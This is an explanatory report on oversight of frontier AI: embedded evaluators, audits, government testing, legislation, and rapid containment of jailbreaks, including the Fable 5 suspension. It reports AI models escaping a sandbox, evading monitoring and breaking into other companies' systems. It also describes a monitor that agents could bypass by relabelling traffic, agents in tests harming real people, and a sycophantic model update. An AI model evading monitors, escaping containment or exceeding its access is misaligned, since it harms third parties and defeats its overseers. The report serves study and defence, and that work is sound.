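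This gap became obvious in July 2026. During internal testing, OpenAI's models exploited a flaw in the sandbox containing them, evaded the company's monitoring and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, and that the press reported a similar case at Meta in August. A check just before public release comes too late to prevent accidents like these, which happen during testing.

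Developers also largely decide whether to invite evaluators. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible". This wording is too vague for an outsider to say that a company broke its promise. Evaluators who find a problem can only report it.

### Embedded assessments

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at GovAI, propose "embedded assessments", in which evaluators work inside the company with access like that of the employees who assess the same risks. The evaluators can test the company's live systems, interview the staff who run them and read internal records such as incident logs, then compare the findings from all three. For instance, an employee might explain why an alert went unread even though the written procedure requires someone to read every alert.

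METR, which tests AI models, carried out the first one in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The system examined only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An agent could avoid the monitor by changing a single setting to relabel its traffic. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a remote test of the model would have been very unlikely to find it.

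The second was an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, after OpenAI agreed to extra visits to address gaps in early drafts of their report. They still couldn't question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they had to give a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

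Both pilots were short, and the flaws they found don't show how many they missed. Charnock and colleagues want the arrangement to become continuous, with a detailed public report at least every three months. They compare it with the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, where the regulator stations at least two people at each site. Continuous access would suit companies that change their models and tools every few weeks, and evaluators could check whether a repair still worked a month later. But evaluators who share an office with a company for years may come to adopt its views, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' coworkers based elsewhere review the findings periodically.

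Developers, for their part, worry that an embedded evaluator could overhear trade secrets and later join a competitor, or that a court could order the evaluator to hand over damaging notes. Company laptops, restricted access and a waiting period before evaluators can work for a rival would deal with most of the first problem. The second is harder to avoid because part of an evaluator's job is to find things the company would prefer to keep quiet.

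One protection Charnock and colleagues mention, a contract that lets a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes, could defeat that purpose. Suppose ten companies have reviews, four go badly, and three of those four withdraw. The public would see one bad result in seven instead of four in ten. Letting developers remove genuine secrets from a report, with a note on where the removals affect its conclusions, protects them without hiding the verdict.

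Embedded evaluators have no power to stop a release either. Under the proposal, they would take serious concerns to a named senior employee, then to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government agency if nobody acted. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised them ongoing access.

### Evaluators whom the developer chooses and pays

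An evaluator can have access to a model without being independent of its developer. A developer that chooses the evaluator, writes the contract and pays for the work can avoid bad results without asking anyone to lie. It can hire a firm known for lenient reports, or limit the evaluation to tests it expects the model to pass.

In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord that commits them to outside audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to conduct one, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could examine a narrow set of controls it had helped design and issue a favourable report that customers would read as approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of auditors' work. She runs a firm that sells accredited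 AI audits and would probably gain from such rules, but the loophole she describes is real. Another auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that without rules, firms that do careful work will lose business to firms that don't.

Other industries have partial remedies. In the United States, a senior member of an audit team can't take a top financial job at the client within a year, and some senior bank examiners face a similar restriction. Neither rule changes who pays. A stronger remedy would have developers pay into a common fund and let a regulator assign the evaluators. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which don't rely on AI developers for money. Their funding comes from the Department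 of Defense and other agencies, so they might be less independent when the government wants a model quickly for its own use.

### Scoring what developers promise

Outsiders who can't inspect a company can at least examine its published commitments. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, all from SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published each of the 780 scores with quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

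Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
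| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The ceiling is useful for answering the complaint that the standard is unrealistic, because it includes only practices that at least one AI company has already written down. The gap is widest in governance, which covers who decides and who checks. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

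A low score doesn't prove that a company is careless, because Stelling and colleagues judged documents. A company that tests thoroughly but writes vaguely would score badly, and one that ignores its own well-written policy would score better than it should. The scores also depended more on whether a commitment was present than on how good it was. The standard comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, so SaferAI was marking companies against its own ideal. Several developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have since rewritten their frameworks.

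The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, examines companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, it collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, including test results, incident records and companies' answers to a survey. Seven experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall grade and the three areas closest to the decision to release a model.

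| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The panel criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause on their own if they approached a dangerous level. It also found that outsiders couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

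The index has its own biases. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, and this credit reflects agreement with the safety movement as much as safe practice. Both SaferAI and the institute's panel ranked Anthropic first, and both found that thresholds were too vague to check and that there was too little independent oversight. However, the two studies partly cover the same documents, and SaferAI's criteria resemble the headings in the institute's framework section, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than fully independent studies would provide.

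### Testing by governments

A government can test for things a private evaluator can't, because it holds classified information about weapons and about how hostile states operate. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests models before release and concentrates on those likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). But it has no legal power to demand a model and relies on the goodwill of the developers, most of them American. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think this arrangement is under threat.

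The American government has its own voluntary scheme, which covers only hacking. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, and officials finished the framework by the August deadline, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Security agencies measure a model's hacking abilities with a classified test. If those abilities exceed a classified threshold, the government asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

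In her article for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. There are also no published criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Secrecy makes some sense, since attackers would learn from a published test what the best models can do, and developers might use it to train their models to pass. Liu's research centres could check the work without publishing it, because their staff can already handle classified material.

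It is unclear how voluntary the scheme is. Hess (2026) raised this doubt in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* in July, a few weeks after the Commerce Department suspended Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. The department used an export-control directive, a tool for keeping sensitive technology from foreign buyers. A developer who knows that officials can do this has a strong reason to accept an invitation to be tested.

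Government testers can cause accidents too. In one of the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and changed how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. Any law that requires more testing of dangerous abilities will also require more places to do that testing safely.

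### The law as of December 2026

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Developers can follow its Code of Practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risks. Those that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office their safety framework, along with a report on each model by the time they release it. They must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one that has already passed, or they have searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. Companies that don't sign must meet the Act's duties in another way.

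The European Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and intervening afterwards is of limited use if the developer has already published the weights.

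California's law, SB 53, applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, say how they use outside evaluators, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law lets companies design their own precautions because they know most about their models, but makes them disclose the evidence and gives officials ways to check it. The evidence should then help lawmakers write better rules.

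Under SB 53, California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation but can't block a release. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue earns that much in less than an hour. The EU could fine the same company up to $300 million. Stelling and colleagues add that it is unclear what would count as violating a framework, and if a company promises only to act "as appropriate", a court has little to judge its conduct against. The law may therefore encourage vague promises. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. Illinois also requires an independent audit every year, though the developer hires the auditor.

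There is no comparable federal law. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September, but it has no enforcement mechanism. Duball reports that Trump called it "morally binding". In early December the companies agreed to dates for several steps, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The agreed dates do not include a deadline for the auditors to finish.

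Members of Congress had made three major proposals by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. They are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is a discussion draft. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for harm that their models autonomously cause to third parties. None of the proposals is close to becoming law while Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is, according to Duball, at an impasse.

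### Whether a government should have to approve a release

Microsoft did not sign the accord and has asked for a stricter system. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for developers' own tests, independent assessment and government testing, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. Government testing before release would be compulsory for the few models that define the frontier. The company's president, Brad Smith, said on 8 December that voluntary disclosure was not enough, as AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026) reported. Under the plan, officials could halt a frontier release by the middle of 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*. The rule would burden companies with the most capable models far more than companies that sell products built on them, and Microsoft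 sells many such products. That is a reason to examine the plan's details, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has taken the opposite approach. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it explains that it would rather develop good practice with the industry than impose requirements, and that this practice could later become formal standards. Developers are more likely to share an embarrassing result with a partner than with a body that could use it to block a launch, and the institute can change its methods without waiting for Parliament.

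*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to a model before release, or any action when AISI and the company disagree about its safety, which is when cooperation matters most. The committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to obtain models and to restrict or halt a release.

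Opponents of compulsory approval argue first that the tests are weak. A medical regulator can refuse a drug because a trial showed that it harmed patients. An AI regulator would often have to rely on a model's failure to complete test tasks, which is poor evidence that the model is safe. Official approval could then create the false confidence that worries Leveson, on a larger scale. A regulator might also struggle to find qualified staff. Trump told reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, and the people who can do it mostly earn more at the companies. Large developers could absorb the cost of an approval process more easily than small ones, and foreign companies could keep publishing open-weight models that British users would download. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the White House accord in *The Joint Commitment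 on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation, but says it leaves questions unanswered.

Some of these objections apply more to a broad licensing system than to Microsoft's plan, which covers only frontier models and would spare most small firms. The point about expertise is partly an argument for paying testers better, and AISI has recruited good people on lower salaries. The problem of foreign models is harder for Britain than for the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. The weakness of the tests is the best objection, but it also counts against letting the developer decide alone, since the developer relies on the same kind of test and has more to gain from interpreting the results favourably.

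As a step between AISI's present position and full approval, a legislature could require developers to hand over their models and evidence, and allow testers to publish their disagreements. This would give testers the access they lack and place little burden on a careful company. It would not stop a developer from releasing a model over the testers' objections, so somebody would still need the power to block a release and a rule for using that power. The Commons committee listed the lack of a definition of acceptable risk as the first gap. Without that definition, developers could predict when an official would block a release no better than the public can now predict when a company will withhold one.

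## Finding and fixing dangerous faults quickly after release

Some faults appear only when the public starts using a model. Many of them are jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, shows that the time needed to find one can vary widely. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that 1,700 hours of attacks on its newest defences had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many different forbidden requests. In April Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt, so better filters will not end the problem.

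Developers therefore also need rapid mitigation, which means detecting, containing and repairing a dangerous fault in a deployed model within hours or days.

### From first warning to updated register

The register entry for the coding assistant listed "a jailbreak that defeats the filter" as a trigger for review. If such a jailbreak appeared, the company would have seven things to do.

1. Detect: the account monitor flags a customer whose requests look like preparation for a break-in, and an analyst confirms that the jailbreak works.
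2. Rate the severity: the analyst checks how many kinds of attack the jailbreak allows, whether it gives criminals anything they could not get elsewhere, and how many accounts are using it.
3. Contain: the head of misuse prevention, who owns the entry, switches off the program-running tool and suspends the accounts involved.
4. Repair: engineers train the filter to recognise the jailbreak and close variants of it.
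5. Check for side effects: they run the new filter on harmless requests and on older jailbreaks, to see whether it blocks honest customers or has stopped catching something it used to catch. The tool then comes back on.
6. Notify: the company warns any organisation that criminals attacked, the authorities, and other developers whose models may have the same weakness.
7. Update the register: the owner records the new source of risk, lowers the figure for how many attempts the filter stops, and works out the residual risk again.

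Containment comes before repair because, on the first day, a crude measure that works in ten minutes is more useful than a precise one that takes a week. The order of the response is otherwise flexible. For example, a hospital whose network is under attack needs a warning immediately, long before engineers finish building a filter.

### Response latency

Response latency is the time from the first appearance of a fault to the moment it can no longer cause harm. Suppose criminals use a jailbreak successfully 40 times a day. If the company takes ten days to stop them, the total is:

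40 × 10 = 400 harmful successes

If it takes two days, the total is 80.

The ten days might consist of seven before anyone at the company notices the fault, one spent rating its severity and two spent repairing it. Halving the repair time would prevent 40 successful attempts, while halving the time before anyone notices would prevent 140. Containment can't make up for slow detection either. If the company blocked 90% of attempts as soon as it had rated the severity, 328 would still succeed, at 40 a day for the first eight days and 4 a day for the last two.

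Assuming a constant 40 successes a day is also optimistic, because people share jailbreaks. If the daily number grew by half each day, there would be 100 successes in two days and about 4,500 in ten, so a delay five times as long would allow about 45 times as many. A company can't know in advance whether a jailbreak will spread this way.

### Learning that something is wrong

Developers who release a model early to learn from its use depend on noticing what goes wrong, and they sometimes don't. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the attack went on for days. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted.

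A developer has to keep records to search them for jailbreaks. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customers' data for Claude Fable 5 so that it can study attacks. The company acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy has real drawbacks with customers.

Outsiders also find jailbreaks, but they often have trouble reporting them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report one. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Unread reports increase response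 latency, as missed alarms do.

OpenAI and Anthropic's programmes for reporting jailbreaks involving biological, chemical and nuclear weapons require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which can stop them from ever discussing what they found, even after the developer fixes it. A researcher who won't sign has no safe way to report the jailbreak, and one who does may not be free to warn a second developer whose model has the same fault. Some secrecy is necessary, since publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed would help criminals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the secrecy to end after a fixed period, as it traditionally has for software flaws.

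They also propose a clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, alert every affected developer at once and publish how long each took to respond. It would be modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and might have a role in such a system. But published response times would be valuable whoever ran it, because outsiders currently have almost no data on how quickly developers respond.

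### Tools of containment

A developer that runs its model on its own servers has several ways to contain a fault.

| Tool | What the developer does | Cost to honest users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter update | Blocks requests that resemble the new attack | Some harmless requests fail | Attackers can vary the attack |
| Account limits | Suspends suspicious accounts or restricts what they can do | Mistaken suspensions | Attackers can open new accounts |
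| Switching off a feature | Removes web search, for example, or the ability to run programs | Everyone loses the feature | The model can still give harmful advice |
| Rollback | Replaces the model with an earlier version | Users lose the improvements | The earlier version may have the same fault |
| Suspension | Takes the model offline | Everyone loses the model | The cost makes developers slow to use it |

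In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update, released on 25 April, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which OpenAI recognised as a possible danger to mental health. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) explains that one cause was training that gave too much weight to users' "thumbs up" ratings.

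OpenAI began to restore the earlier version on 28 April. By 29 April it had finished for free users and expected to finish for paying users later that day. The response latency was therefore about four days.

Rollback suited this fault better than a filter would have. Flattery can turn up in an answer about anything, so there was no set of requests to block, but OpenAI had the earlier version ready and knew how it behaved. Rollback works well for faults introduced by an update, but it is much less useful against a new jailbreak, which may also work on the old version. It also can't undo what people did on the model's advice between 25 and 29 April.

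OpenAI then published a detailed account of the failure and of how it tests updates. Willison (2025), a software developer who had called the company's first explanation "relatively thin", compared the second to a good report on a service outage. Such reports let other developers add a fault to their own risk registers before it occurs in their models.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

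None of these tools works on published weights, because the copies are on other people's machines. The developer can release a corrected version, but this doesn't overwrite the old one, and a criminal who uses the fault has no reason to switch. Hosting websites can remove the weights, which slows new downloads but doesn't affect existing copies. The developer could also withdraw the licence, and honest companies would probably comply.

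Response latency has no upper limit for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot make everyone delete their copies. If 10,000 people have downloaded the model and 99% of them delete it when asked, a hundred copies remain. These are probably held by the people the developer was most worried about, any of whom can put the files back online. Mitigation then has to happen elsewhere, for instance by repairing the software that the model could help someone attack.

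### Experiments with fast repairs

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google considers disclosure programmes the wrong solution for jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Experiments suggest that some can be fixed much more quickly.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a defence could learn to block a whole family of jailbreaks from a few examples. The study used six families and three target models, including GPT-4o, each with a separate filter that checked incoming requests. For each family, the defence saw as few as one successful jailbreak. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of it, aimed at different harmful goals, and the researchers used these to adapt the defence. The best of the five methods they tried was to retrain the filter on the imitations together with harmless requests.

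Given one example from each family of attacks, the retrained filter cut the success rate of new attacks from the same families more than 240-fold. It cut the success rate of variants that attackers might invent to get around the repair more than 15-fold. If 48% of attacks had succeeded before, under 0.2% of new attacks from the same families and under 3.2% of the variants would succeed afterward. Generating more imitations helped a great deal, but using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

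This method hardly increased refusals of harmless requests. Refusals might rise more on other chats, because Peng and colleagues drew the harmless requests for training and testing from the same collection, and the filter could have adapted to it. The models are also old now. The most important limitation is that the experiment begins when somebody already has an example. It assumes that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after the model has given it, and detection was the longest part of the ten days in the earlier calculation.

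*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that has done this work in a commercial product. Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, uses it to update the small model that screens requests and answers for its customers. When staff confirm that a new threat is getting through, they collect at least 30 examples. AI agents then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless samples, discard the poor-quality ones, focus on those that the screening model gets wrong, and retrain it.

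| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm the threat and prepare examples | 2 hours |
| Agents write new samples | 5 hours |
| Agents check and select them | 3 hours |
| Retraining | 6 hours |
| Total | 16 hours |

Two of the six updates that Ming and colleagues studied in detail needed another round of training, which brought the total to 24 hours. The company's staff used to take 40 to 90 hours per threat. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of the 15 new threats that required an update. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and people took over.

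To limit side effects, the system scores each new filter from 0 to 100, deducting points for missing threats and for blocking harmless requests. A filter goes into use only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than five points on any earlier threat. In one case, the old filter caught 43% of requests for help with gambling and wrongly blocked 18% of harmless requests on the subject. The new one caught 99% and wrongly blocked 1.5%, so a repair can reduce both kinds of error.

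The score on the first of the six threats was 96.7 when the filter learned it and 96.2 after five more updates. It could in principle have dropped 25 points, because each filter is compared with the one before it and an older threat could lose five points in every update. Each update starts from the same base model, so the company can discard a bad one without affecting the next.

The full response takes longer than 16 hours, because that figure counts only from when staff confirm the threat. For an unfamiliar kind of harmful content, the automatic monitor alerts staff only after it has found a cluster of at least 30 similar conversations. A fault that produced 40 a day would reach that number within a day, but one that produced three a week would take ten weeks. The system also handles only single requests and replies, so it doesn't cover attacks spread over a long conversation. Ming and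 colleagues kept the requirement that staff confirm threats first because an attacker who could trigger updates at will might train the filter incorrectly.

### How fast is fast enough

How fast developers need to find and fix a fault depends on how quickly it can lead to harm. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) apply this idea in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which describes a safety case for an imaginary AI assistant. They focus on novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. As in the payment fraud example, the yearly risk is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the damage per success. Clymer and colleagues call the assistant's marginal risk its uplift. Safeguards lower the uplift because people who must spend weeks getting round filters and replacing banned accounts have less time for the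 project itself, and many give up.

With invented numbers, suppose novices make 20 attempts a year and each success does £50 million of damage. If their chance of success is 1% without the assistant, 1.5% with the safeguarded assistant and 6% with no safeguards, the uplift is:

Safeguards working: 20 × (1.5% – 1%) × £50m = £5m a year

Safeguards defeated: 20 × (6% – 1%) × £50m = £50m a year

When a universal jailbreak appears, the risk rises gradually from the first figure to the second, because novices still need time to do the work. Suppose the yearly rate climbs steadily over six months and the developer's limit is £20 million. The rate would cross that limit after two months, but a developer that repairs the fault within one month would keep it at or below £12.5 million.

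Clymer and colleagues simulated this many times with their own example figures, and the risk took three months to cross their limit. The developer in their safety case promises to correct any dangerous change within one month, which leaves two months to spare. It also updates its filters every 24 hours, pays people who report jailbreaks, and can restrict access to the assistant if no repair works. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response before release.

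The three-month figure is not a general finding. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and they call the one-month promise arbitrary. The simulation assumes that a jailbreak doesn't change how many people try to misuse the model, although a well-publicised one might attract more. The result also depends on harm developing slowly. If the climb in the invented example took two weeks instead of six months, the rate would cross the limit in less than five days. A criminal who needs only a few answers to attack a hospital's network may finish before any developer could respond. In such cases, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem, a developer has to rely on stopping the first attempt.

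### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a dispute over one jailbreak led to a model being suspended worldwide. The dates below come from Anthropic's 12 June statement and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), except for the events of 11 June and the time the models went offline, which come from Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
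| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells White House officials and the Treasury Secretary that Amazon's researchers have jailbroken Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's order reaches Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and both models are offline by 10 pm |
| 26 June | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
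| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

Other accounts give different dates. Corsummit (2026) says Fable returned on 18 June, after six days, but Herrera and Nolan reported that evening that it was still offline, and CNAS reported the same on 26 June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) counts 18 days, which is correct for the time until the controls were lifted, but users waited one more day.

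The order barred foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company couldn't check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Greenberg Traurig's law firm briefing, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Nationality was an odd basis for containing a jailbreak, since American criminals could have used the jailbreak too.

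The two sides disagree about how serious the fault was. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company argued that a "narrow potential jailbreak" was no reason to recall a product, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt all new frontier releases.

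The government's case is less detailed. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told a congressional committee in July that the order rested on the government's own risk assessment and that no review by other departments had been necessary. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complained that Anthropic had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough. According to Herrera and Nolan's source, the company had 90 minutes to respond and no earlier warning that officials saw Fable as a national security threat.

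Anthropic's tests are the best public evidence on the fault, and they suggest that it added little to what attackers could already do. But Anthropic had an interest in that result because it wanted its product available again, and the government has not published an assessment to compare with the tests.

The suspension contained the problem within five hours of the order. The repair was a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. Sangfor's far smaller filter takes about a day to retrain, so training probably accounts for little of the 19 days. Talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. The two sides had no agreed way to decide how bad the jailbreak was or what repair would be good enough, and every user had to wait during the suspension while they worked that out.

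### Rating a jailbreak

Anthropic responded by drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic published an early version at the start of July. It covers only jailbreaks related to cybersecurity and scores each one on four axes:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
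- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores determines one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, for instance if no fix is expected soon, but they can't lower it. This prevents a developer from downgrading a fault after scoring it, though the developer can still choose low scores in the first place.

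A jailbreak that provides no capability gain is rated CJS-0, regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else had would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would provide no capability gain. By Anthropic's account of its tests, the jailbreak that took Fable offline would also score at or near zero for capability gain.

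The score again measures marginal risk, against the same baseline that shifts as other models are released. If three rivals release models that will help anyone break into a network, a jailbreak that gets a fourth model to do so adds little risk and scores low, even though criminals may be using it every day. The power to raise a score could deal with such a case, but the draft doesn't require anyone to use it.

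Resilient Cyber's criticism draws on the history of CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale that security teams use to rate software flaws. For years, American government agencies set repair deadlines by CVSS scores, which don't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected system matters. Some organisations later got the same protection with an eighth of the work by ranking flaws on their predicted chance of attack, and the government has since changed its method. Anthropic's scale has a similar gap, because none of its four axes covers where the model is running. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot.

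Resilient Cyber also argues that an independent body should own the scale, because companies shouldn't set the standard for judging their own products. It suggests OWASP, a software security non-profit where Resilient Cyber's author helped found a rival scoring system. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale and want other developers to join, but they point out that developers still do the grading and gain from low grades. They propose letting independent experts hear appeals.

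A score is useful only if it leads to action, and so far the draft includes little about what action to take. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start containment as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It also says a team will watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It gives no deadlines for the lower severity levels.

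### A standing procedure for governments

CNAS published its plan while Fable was still offline. Under the plan, the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, would handle jailbreaks. The two agencies would meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead. When someone reported a jailbreak, they would reproduce it, try it on other companies' models, rate it, inform the rest of the government and decide what to make public.

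Officials could have addressed the main factual dispute over Fable by trying Amazon's technique on another company's model, such as GPT-5.5, before sending the order. They would then have known whether Anthropic's defence was true.

CNAS also uses four axes, which only partly match Anthropic's.

| What the axis measures | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the jailbreak makes available | Capability gain | Unlocks |
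| Range of requests it works for | Breadth | Universality |
| How many people can obtain it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Effort needed to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponisation | – |
| Whether it works for one reply, a conversation or a long task by an agent | – | Depth |

Depth partly fills the gap that Resilient Cyber identified, because a jailbreak that lasts through hours of an agent's independent work can do more damage than one that yields a single answer.

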